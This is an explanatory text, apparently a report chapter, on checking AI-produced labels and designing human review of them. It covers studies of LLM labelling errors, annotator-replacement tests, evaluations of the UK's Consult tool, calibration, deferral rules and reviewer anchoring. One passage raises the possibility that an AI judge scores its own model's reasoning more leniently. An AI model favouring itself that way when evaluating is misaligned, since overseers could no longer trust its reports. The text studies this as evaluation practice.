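Errors do more harm when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose the managers ask whether damp is more common in the older blocks. Half of the 10,000 complaints come from those blocks, and the true share of complaints about damp is 24% in both older and newer blocks. The AI finds 87.5% of the damp complaints in each group. But tenants in older blocks often mention draughts and rotten frames, and the AI wrongly marks 16% of their other complaints as damp, against 8% in the newer blocks. It therefore reports a damp share of 33% for the older blocks and 27% for the newer ones, even though its overall accuracy is about 0.88. With 5,000 complaints in each group, that gap is far too large to be chance, and it comes entirely from the AI's errors.

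Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting a speaker's stance or political ideology, from 21 published studies and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels under different prompts. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups (for example, whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones) and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

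The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. More of the errors were missed effects than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models. Even when a model's labels correctly revealed an effect, the estimated size of the effect was often wrong.

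Baumann and colleagues found that an analyst seeking a particular result could choose among the tested models and a handful of paraphrased prompts to produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The same approach could hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. A reader of the finished study would see one sensible prompt and one respectable model, and could hardly tell that the analyst had tried others.

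The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the usual significance threshold, p = 0.05. Near it, error rates approached 70%. The headline figure therefore partly reflects a harsh standard, because a result that moves from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. A second team of human labellers would probably have flipped many of those results too. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but better accuracy would only partly help. Of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for, a model's performance on the task explained 8% and the choice of prompt less than 1%. Agreement among human labellers did not correlate with the risk.

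Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 ways to reduce it. With 100 human labels and no AI labels, false positives fell to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Statistical corrections, including design-based supervised learning, reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The housing example shows why. With 200 expert labels from each group of blocks, the department can correct both shares, and the false gap of 6 points disappears. But the interval around the corrected gap extends about 7 points either side, so the department would usually miss a real gap of 5 points too. To detect small differences reliably, it would need more than these 400 labels or an AI that makes fewer errors. The researchers recommend that analysts register their choice of model and prompt in advance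 and report every combination they tried. A department that tests several prompts against its surveyors' labels could easily do the same.

### Whether an AI can take an expert's place

A kappa of 0.70 between the AI and the surveyors is poor if the surveyors nearly always agree with each other, and excellent if they agree only half the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test, which needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

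The test leaves out one person at a time. With three surveyors, it first sets A aside and checks whether her label or the AI's better matches B's and C's labels on each complaint. Suppose that over 100 complaints the two match equally well on 70, the AI does better on 12 and A does better on 18. The AI is then at least as good as A on 82% of complaints, and A is at least as good as the AI on 88%. Because AI labels are much cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human's figure. The AI "wins" against A if its 82% is significantly higher than 88% minus ε. The analyst repeats this for B and C, adjusts for running several tests, and may replace the humans if the AI wins against at least half of them.

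The result depends heavily on ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The AI in this example wins clearly at 0.2 (t = −2.6) but not at 0.1 (t = −0.7). An AI that is somewhat worse than every expert can therefore pass. That may be acceptable for sorting restaurant reviews, but ε is largest for experts, whose work often has the highest stakes. A department that decides about people's homes could well choose a smaller ε.

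Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o generation. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results also varied within the task of judging photographs of skin lesions, where the models passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a border is irregular. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt improved nearly all the models, but asking them to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

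In many projects, crowd-workers come and go, so no group of people labels all the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a successor that does not require a record of who gave which label. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human labels each, swaps one human label per item for the AI's, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. It calculates agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows for several labellers and missing labels.

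The allowance in this version depends on how much people already disagree. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.70, its disagreement is 0.30, so the panel with the AI must keep its alpha above 0.67. The AI passes only if it stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the random draws.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%), and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task, so a department can't rely on a model's success on other tasks. About 100 items were often enough to tell whether a model passed. The researchers advise using the test only if agreement between people, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2, since below that there is hardly a shared judgement for the AI to match. They also warn that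 an AI can pass without reflecting the views of a smaller group of labellers.

Both tests use the surveyors' shared judgement as the standard. If all three surveyors blame closed windows out of habit, an AI that tends to do the same will pass easily.

### Two clinicians and an AI judge

Published checks often depart from the five steps, which affects what their scores mean. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) studied how language models reason about people with conditions such as depression or schizophrenia. They work at BetterHelp, an online therapy company. With clinical psychologists, they drew up eight categories of stigma, such as assuming that someone is dangerous. Language models then tagged passages of reasoning that might fit a category.

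The team drew 100 of the tagged passages at random. Two clinicians independently rated how stigmatising each was, from 1 (none) to 5 (overt), and assigned categories. They met to discuss every passage where their ratings differed by more than a point. The team then removed passages with an average rating below 2 and those where the stigma appeared only when the model was playing a therapist, which left 49.

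On those 49 passages, the clinicians' ratings were within one point of each other 93.9% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.748. But they had read 100 passages, and agreement on the full set could be higher or lower. The removals suggest that many of the AI's first tags were weak. Because every passage came from the tagged set, this round of checking could not reveal stigma that the tagging had missed.

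The team then had Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, label the whole dataset, and compared its labels with people's on 100 examples. Precision was 95.1% and recall 91.6%, counting a tag as correct only if both the category and the severity matched. These figures are high for a task on which two clinicians often differed by a point. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the people labelled the examples before seeing any AI tags.

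Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning of eight models, including its own. It did well in some cases. On a description of someone with ordinary daily troubles, it received 18 stigma tags, while the other models received 40 to 58. Opus 4.5 may reason with more restraint, or it may judge its own way of writing more leniently, just as the AI in the housing example treated older and newer blocks differently. A high F1 over all models together can't distinguish the two explanations, but counting the judge's errors separately for each model could.

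### Finding causal claims in interviews

Much of the housing dispute is about causes, and an AI can label causal claims too. A tenant who writes "the fan broke in October and by Christmas the wall was black" is claiming that the broken fan caused the mould. Causal Map (2025), which makes software for analysing such claims, announced a validation study in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology*. The study examined whether language models identify causal claims in texts, such as interview transcripts, well enough to be useful.

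The study deliberately limited the AI to finding and summarising claims. The AI doesn't model the whole system or estimate how strongly one thing causes another. Researchers can then assess how much evidence there is for each link. Causal Map calls the results encouraging. The limit is sensible because a person can check each claim against the sentence it came from. Someone also has to code a few transcripts from scratch to find claims the AI missed. These checks can only confirm that tenants made a claim, so someone still has to inspect the fans to find out whether it is true.

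### Consult and the UK's public consultations

The largest of these checks concerns Consult, a tool that the UK government uses to sort replies to public consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built it. Consult first drafts a list of themes from all the replies to a question. The officials running the consultation then add, edit or remove themes and sign off the list, which serves as the codebook. Finally, a language model assigns each reply to one or more of the themes.

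Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies to 17 questions. Two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 replies in the first phase, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 in the second. The evaluators calculated F1 for each reply and averaged the scores. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer wants A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

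| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were at least as good as those from a human process, because they were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' were to each other. The figures can't support that conclusion, because the reviewers saw each reply with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks only if they thought it necessary. Two people who start from the same ticks and make their own changes will usually end up further from each other than from where they started. If each independently leaves 73% of replies unchanged, both will leave only 53% unchanged, and they can match on the rest only by making the same changes. The design therefore gives Consult an advantage even if its themes are mediocre.

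The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their standard Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The corrections had little effect on which themes ranked highest. Only four of 140 common themes moved more than two places in the ranking. That is probably the most relevant result for a minister who wants to know the main concerns. The evaluators also found practically no difference in the rate of corrections between people with and without a disability (27.0% and 27.6%).

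On replies from an organised campaign, each reviewed by two people, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per reply, Consult's F1 rose to 0.86. The evaluation calls these findings sufficiently encouraging. F1 could have nearly doubled because the themes had improved, or because the later reviewers changed fewer ticks. Blind labels on even a few hundred replies would have distinguished between these explanations.

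In an earlier evaluation, on the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, according to the government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Comparing these figures favours Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its own evaluations, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64–69% of replies.

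The sign-off of themes deserves at least as much checking, because a missing theme affects every reply that should have had it. In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of replies, which the evaluators took as a sign that the list was complete enough. This test is useful but lenient, because a reviewer may well choose a theme that fits only loosely, such as "windows kept shut" for a complaint about a jammed window. *Insights* reports that officials in an evaluation with the Scottish Government found sign-off cognitively demanding. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the same work, lists better detection of missing themes as one of the improvements needed.

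The Department for Transport has a similar tool, and its reviewers have spent most of their time on the themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes how several language models then vote on which theme each reply belongs to. Voting removes some random errors, but models that make the same mistake will outvote one that classifies the reply correctly, so a sample of expert labels is still useful.

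By July 2026, demand for Consult exceeded capacity, and the government's registration page, *Consult* (2026), announced a full rollout across government for 2027. The newest evaluation of Consult on the Incubator's list dates from September 2025, so it matters how much checking each consultation will get. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the government's claim that, for the water review, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. Reviewers in the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds per reply. At that speed, experts could check about 4,200 replies in 22 hours. If those replies are chosen at random and the experts label them blind, that is plenty to correct the totals, but the other 46,000 or so replies keep the themes Consult gave them.

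## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A surveyor would have to check all 10,000 of the housing department's complaints to find the roughly 1,200 errors in the AI's labels. At six minutes each, that would take her 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The department could pay for that, or it could have her read only some of the complaints: those on which the AI reports low confidence, those on which two AI models disagree, or a random share.

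### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the AI's label is right, L the cost of a wrong label, r the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. Keeping the AI's label has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If a surveyor judges the complaint afresh, the department pays r and still expects to lose eL through her mistakes. It should therefore send the complaint to her when

(1 − p)L > r + eL, or equivalently p < 1 − e − r/L

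Suppose a wrong label costs £100, a review costs £4 and surveyors are wrong 5% of the time. A review is then worthwhile when p, the probability that the AI's label is correct, is below 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. At p = 0.80, keeping the AI's label costs £20 on average and a review costs £9 including surveyor errors, so the complaint goes to a surveyor. At p = 0.97, keeping the AI's label costs only £3 on average, so it is kept without review. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

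The right threshold depends on the complaint. If a mistake about a sick child's bedroom costs £400, the threshold rises to 0.94. In a category so hard to classify that surveyors are wrong 20% of the time, it falls to 0.76, because a review is less likely to correct a mistake. The rule also assumes that the AI's answer doesn't influence the surveyor's, so the surveyor must not see it first.

To compare the options, suppose the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is 98% on 6,000 labels, 90% on 2,000 and 56% on the other 2,000, which gives the 1,200 errors. Suppose also that a second model gives a different label to 2,500 complaints, including 900 that the AI mislabeled.

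| Rule | Complaints reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 0 | 1,200 | £120,000 |
| Review all | 10,000 | 500 | £90,000 |
| Review those below 0.91 | 4,000 | 320 | £48,000 |
| Review those on which the models disagree | 2,500 | 425 | £52,500 |
| Review a random 4,000 | 4,000 | 920 | £108,000 |

Reviewing every complaint leaves more errors than reviewing 4,000, because the full review includes a group of complaints on which the surveyor is wrong 5% of the time and the AI only 2%. The result for disagreement depends heavily on the invented figure of 900. Random review is a poor way to find errors, but it has another use, covered below under confident labels.

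A review also costs more when the surveyors are busy, since each new complaint in the queue delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that falls as the backlog grows. If the delay adds £10 to the cost of a review, the department's threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.81.

A harder problem is that the reviewer may know things that aren't in the system's data. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where reviews are free, so each decision should go to whoever is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI is right on 92% of complaints. A surveyor is right on 99% of those from estates she has inspected and 80% of the rest, and each group makes up half. Her average is 89.5%, so a system that used only that average would never send her a complaint. Sending her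 just the complaints from estates she has inspected would raise overall accuracy to 95.5%. The department can record which estates those are, but it can't record everything she has learned over the years.

### How far to trust the AI's confidence

Overconfidence by the AI can eliminate nearly all the savings from review. Suppose the AI reports 95% confidence on the 2,000 complaints where it is right only 56% of the time. Those complaints now skip review, and the surveyors read only the 2,000 on which it reports 90%. The total cost is £118,000, which is £2,000 less than with no review.

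The department can get a confidence figure by asking the model to state one, or by running the model several times and seeing how often it gives the same answer. *HyPAC* (2026), a system for dividing labelling between models and people, can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment it writes, though commercial services often don't provide these. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) got no usable probabilities from any of the 19 language models they tested in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, so they asked each model to state its confidence.

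They gave the models 18 labelling tasks, such as detecting stance, politeness and misinformation, and based their main comparisons on 15 of them. To measure calibration error, they grouped labels by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. These are medians across tasks for five of the models:

| Model | Calibration error | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those labels |
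|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

If a department sent only labels below 90% confidence to a person, about 860 of every 1,000 labels would skip review, based on GPT-5.6 Luna's figures, and over 300 of those would be wrong. With Claude Fable 5.1, about 190 would skip review and roughly 9 of those would be wrong, but people would have to read the other 810.

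The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the OpenAI and Google models, which ran at a low reasoning setting. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of 15 models, found that GPT-5 was worse calibrated at its low setting than at its standard one. Some of the errors are also debatable, because trained people disagree about labels such as ideology.

A model's calibration on one category poorly predicts its calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each category instead of text. On a task about empathy in support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of items but right on only 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. It was best calibrated on Indian English dialect, where they had expected its calibration to be worse. They advise checking confidence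 against a small set of expert labels for each concept before relying on any threshold.

Such a check can make a model usable if it is overconfident but ranks its answers well. If the labels it gives 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the officers can treat 95% as 80%. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found some ranking ability even on open mathematical conjectures. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. Its stated chances ranked a success above a failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This kind of correction would not help with Jev's empathy labels, because the confident ones were hardly more accurate than the rest.

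*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. With such a model, a threshold of 0.91 would send almost nothing to a person. This matters because small models are cheap and can run on the department's own computers, which makes them attractive for sorting thousands of complaints.

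### Why confident labels still need a random audit

Once a complaint skips review, nobody finds out whether its label was right. Saketos and colleagues point out that this can make overconfidence permanent. If experts happen to agree with the first few labels they review at some confidence level, the system stops sending them such complaints and never gets the evidence that would correct the overconfidence.

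To address this, the algorithm starts by assuming that the AI is always wrong at every confidence level, and raises its estimate of the AI's accuracy only as expert reviews come in. Under the algorithm's formula, with 10,000 complaints and a fixed threshold of 0.91, the AI would need 122 right answers in a row at one confidence level before complaints at that level could skip review.

This works if the AI's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, as Saketos and colleagues assume. But accuracy may change if the supplier updates the model or a new complaint form changes how tenants describe damp. The algorithm could miss this change at the confidence levels where it no longer selects outputs for review.

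A random audit provides ongoing evidence of how accurate the AI's most confident labels are. The surveyors could check a random 300 of the 6,000 most confident labels for £1,200, again without seeing the AI's answers. They should find about 6 errors if the AI really is right 98% of the time, but about 45 if it is right only 85% of the time. The surveyors' labels can also help correct the department's totals.

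A smaller audit may be inconclusive. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a paper on software for labelling fictional characters' actions, reports a check of 100 random AI annotations. The researcher rated 95% of them completely correct, with an interval from 89% to 98%. That interval would include the housing department's threshold of 0.91, so the officers still wouldn't know whether these labels could safely skip review.

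### Sending disputed labels to experts

If a complaint has only one correct label and two models label it differently, at least one of them is wrong, which is a good reason to ask a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses this approach for historical documents. Its human judges see two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion, which should reduce anchoring.

Reviewing only the outputs on which models disagree can miss mistakes they share. If both models read "window stuck" as "windows kept shut", nobody reviews the complaint. Combining agreement with confidence helps somewhat. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling environmental, social and governance material, can accept a label automatically when all its models agree and their confidence is high enough. Requiring full agreement and at least 90% confidence gave better calibration than using confidence alone.

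A study of a school physics test shows how much reading this could save. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the test's Q-matrix, a table that maps each question to the skills it needs or the misconceptions it can reveal. The expert Q-matrix published with the test links its 26 questions about heat and temperature to misconceptions such as the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials. The researchers had language models draw up their own Q-matrices and label each proposed link as high, medium or low confidence.

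The comparison covered 884 possible links, of which the expert map contains 76. GPT-5 proposed 93 with high confidence, and 41 of those were in the expert map. The two maps differed on 87 links, 52 found only in GPT-5's map and 35 found only in the expert map. Reviewing only those 87 links instead of all 884 would cut the reading by about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues propose this division of work but didn't test it. In their experiment, five physics education researchers all annotated the same five questions and explained their reasoning, and the team put these examples into the prompt. GPT-5's confidence was still useful, since the expert map contained 44% of GPT-5's high-confidence links, 17% of its medium-confidence links and 7% of its low-confidence links.

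The experts may have missed some of the disputed links. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers of about 614 students to see how well each map predicted right and wrong answers. GPT-5's high-confidence map, made with the experts' examples, scored 0.780 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the expert map scored 0.717. The researchers acknowledge that a better fit doesn't prove that students hold those misconceptions. But it is a good reason for experts to review the disputed links with an open mind instead of just restoring their own. They would also need to check a sample of the links on which the maps agree, since both maps could leave out the same misconception.

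### Asking a person about part of an item

So far a person has reviewed either a whole item or none of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) models a finer choice, called dispatching, in which an AI scores every aspect of a case and a person judges only a few. The aim is to choose the aspects that best improve the prediction of a final score.

In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

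β² × Var(residual)

The residual is the part of the human's judgement that the AI's scores don't predict, and β is how strongly it affects the final score. Suppose one aspect has β = 2 and a residual variance of 0.04, and another has β = 0.5 and a residual variance of 0.09. The AI predicts the human's view of the second aspect less well, but asking the human about the first is worth about seven times as much (2² × 0.04 = 0.16, against 0.5² × 0.09 = 0.0225).

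Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had three inexpensive models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) score the papers on these aspects. The target was each paper's average reviewer score out of ten.

When asked directly for that score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.87 points on average. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A regression on its aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three aspects lowered it to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI. The results for the other two models were nearly as close.

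The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed list of those three did just as well, so a conference could skip the algorithm once it had the list. Choosing aspects by predicted disagreement between the AI and the reviewers did clearly worse. If an AI rates every paper's clarity too high by the same amount, it will always disagree with people, but subtracting that amount fixes the error without human review.

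The study used old reviews rather than having reviewers work this way. A language model extracted the "human judgements" from those reviews, and the scores in the same reviews made up the target. When the researchers predicted other reviewers' scores instead, human judgements on three aspects still gave 89% to 94% of the improvement from adding all ten to the AI's scores. The researchers make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer must read most of a paper to judge even one aspect.

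The rule also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations list some aspects that a person always judges, and give a random share of cases a full review. For example, a housing department could have surveyors always judge the danger to health and leave the AI to record which room has the mould.

### A formal check before the engineer

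For some kinds of output, software can reject bad proposals before a person reviews them. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such a system for railway data at CLEARSY, a French engineering company. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about speed limits and the positions of balises, devices on the track that send information to passing trains. Anthropic's Claude drafts scenarios for a train simulator and rules for checking the data. A solver applies the rules to the data, the simulator tests whether it can load the scenarios, and engineers review the drafts and the results.

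One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver checks every relevant pair and reports any that are too close. In a test of 42 rules on data with deliberate errors, 28 rules passed, 7 found planted violations, and 7 returned "none" because the data contained nothing they applied to. The "none" result is useful because it separates rules that passed from rules that had nothing to check, such as a rule about the length of track loops when the data contains no loops.

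The checker can't catch a wrong rule. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule must express 5 metres as 500. If the rule uses 5 instead, the solver will approve two balises 10 centimetres apart. Claude drafts both the rules and the scenarios, so one misunderstanding could end up in both. An engineer has to compare each rule with the official specification.

It also cannot catch an error that no rule covers. The team drew 147 rules from the specifications, of which 43 can be checked with the available track data. It had written 22 of those 43, along with 60 engineering rules of its own. Lecomte and Germain describe only one rejection in detail, a minor one in which the simulator did not load a scenario because it lacked the required digital fingerprints. They had not yet published the results of the human review, so it is unclear how many wrong rules the engineers catch.

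The housing department could write a similar rule that allows the label "leak reported, no visit" only if the repair log shows no visit. If a contractor logs visits he never made, the checker would reject the correct label every time.

### Why this works less well for problem statements

A label is one choice from a fixed list, so the AI can divide 100% probability among all the labels. If it gives "fan broken" 70%, the other labels share the remaining 30%.

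A problem statement has no such list of alternatives. The department could ask for a confidence figure for each sentence, and "Tenants report mould in bedrooms" might well deserve 99%. But the missing sentence about leaks gets no score. A draft could therefore have high, perfectly calibrated confidence in every sentence and still give managers the wrong idea of the problem. Random audits can also overlook omissions. *LLM_annotate* warns that its check of 100 annotations doesn't count relevant actions the AI missed.

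Comparing several drafts can help. If three drafts out of ten mention leaks, an officer has good reason to look into the leaks. But if the complaint form had no question about repairs and few tenants brought them up, all ten drafts may leave repairs out.

A wrong problem statement can also do more damage than a wrong label, which affects only one complaint. It can send all 1,200 damp complaints from one winter towards the wrong remedy. At £100 each, that would cost £120,000, far more than even two days of an officer's time. The department should have a person review every problem statement, and she should read the repair log and visit a few flats before she reads the draft.

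## How seeing the AI's answer affects the reviewer

Seeing the AI's label first changes how a surveyor reads a complaint. Suppose a tenant writes that there is no air in the bathroom and that the window hasn't moved since its frame swelled. If the surveyor has already seen the AI's label, "windows kept shut", the first half of the sentence seems to confirm it and she may skim the second half, an effect called anchoring. If the AI has been right all morning, she may also show automation bias by accepting the label without reading the complaint properly.

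According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer who accepts "windows kept shut" makes an error of commission, while one who approves a problem statement that leaves out the leaks makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to avoid because nothing in the text looks wrong.

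Carelessness only partly explains automation bias and complacency about automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention. A surveyor with 300 complaints in her queue has good reason to spend less time on labels that are usually right, but she can't tell in advance which ones are wrong.

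### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let E be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. After the review, the errors she missed are still there, and her own new errors come on top:

error after review = E(1 − d) + (1 − E)w

Reviewers who see the AI's labels can raise the error rate when the AI is already accurate. Suppose surveyors who see the labels correct 60% of the wrong ones and change 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the AI mislabels 10% of complaints, review lowers the error rate to 5.8% (4% left uncorrected plus 1.8% introduced). If the AI mislabels only 2%, review raises the error rate to about 2.8% (0.8% left uncorrected plus nearly 2% introduced), because there are 49 right labels for every wrong one.

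Review reduces errors only if

Ed > (1 − E)w, or equivalently E > w / (w + d)

With these figures, the surveyor's review improves the labels only if the AI is wrong on more than 3.2% of complaints. If the department buys a better model, a surveyor who improved the labels last year could make them worse this year, even if she is just as careful. Review can still be worthwhile below 3.2% if the errors she catches do more harm than the ones she makes. At an AI error rate of 2%, the errors she catches would have to be about 1.6 times as harmful, before counting her wages.

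Anchoring lowers both d and w. A surveyor who labels complaints without seeing the AI's answer and is wrong 5% of the time would correct 95% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct labels. When she sees the AI's answer, she accepts more of its labels, both right and wrong.

| AI's error rate | Error after review if she sees the AI's label | Error after review if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
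| 20% | 9.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 5% |

In this example, showing reviewers the AI's answer leads to fewer errors than having them judge independently if the AI is wrong on less than about 8% of complaints. If the AI's error rate is below 3.2%, though, the department would do better with no review at all.

But a department that selects complaints for review will mostly choose ones the AI is more likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 27% of the 4,000 complaints on which it reported less than 91% confidence. Surveyors who judged those complaints afresh would leave 200 errors. If they saw the AI's labels and corrected only 60% of the wrong ones, they would leave about 490. At £100 per error, showing them the labels would cost the department about £29,000 extra.

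The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how often errors occur. In visual search experiments, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a bag, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A surveyor who finds one wrong label in fifty may likewise stop expecting errors. If d drops from 60% to 30% at an AI error rate of 2%, the error rate after review rises from 2.8% to 3.4%. Boredom probably adds to this. In a 12-week study of a team building a chatbot for university teachers, the experts involved reported fatigue with repetitive tasks (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*).

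Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (E = 12.5%). The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 (d = 34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 where the AI was right (w = 10%). Their final error rate was 17.4%, below the 29.2% they had without help but above the AI's 12.5%.

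In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the physician first answered wrongly and did not switch to the right answer. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the questions came from existing test sets that the model may have seen in training. Still, rejecting the AI's right answers lowered these physicians' accuracy slightly more than accepting its wrong ones. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people often stop relying on a machine because of its false alarms. If the housing department's AI labels every burst pipe as damp, the surveyors may well start ignoring all its damp labels.

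### Labels that move towards the suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows, in an experiment with 410 crowd-workers, that AI suggestions can strongly affect the labels people choose. The experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

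One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of labels from GPT-4 under each quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form. The last two rows of the table compare the group that saw no suggestions with the group that saw the list without the note. The other rows cover all three groups that saw suggestions.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
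|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The AI's suggestions didn't save people any time, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made people more confident and made them feel they understood the task better, but people did about equally well with and without them on test questions with clear answers. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

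Schroeder and colleagues don't show that the suggested labels were worse. Crowd-workers often disagreed with each other when they worked without suggestions, and GPT-4 may sometimes have labeled a quote more accurately than they did. But showing workers the suggestions would change what a health department learned. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest reason for vaccine decisions that workers identified without suggestions, but it tied for second most common when they had them. That result might persuade the department to spend its budget on leaflets full of statistics.

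The jump in F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 is the more serious problem for anyone testing an AI system, because GPT-4's labels were exactly the same in both comparisons. Only the answer key had changed. When reviewers start from the AI's labels, the AI's apparent error rate is the share of labels they change:

apparent error rate = Ed + (1 − E)w

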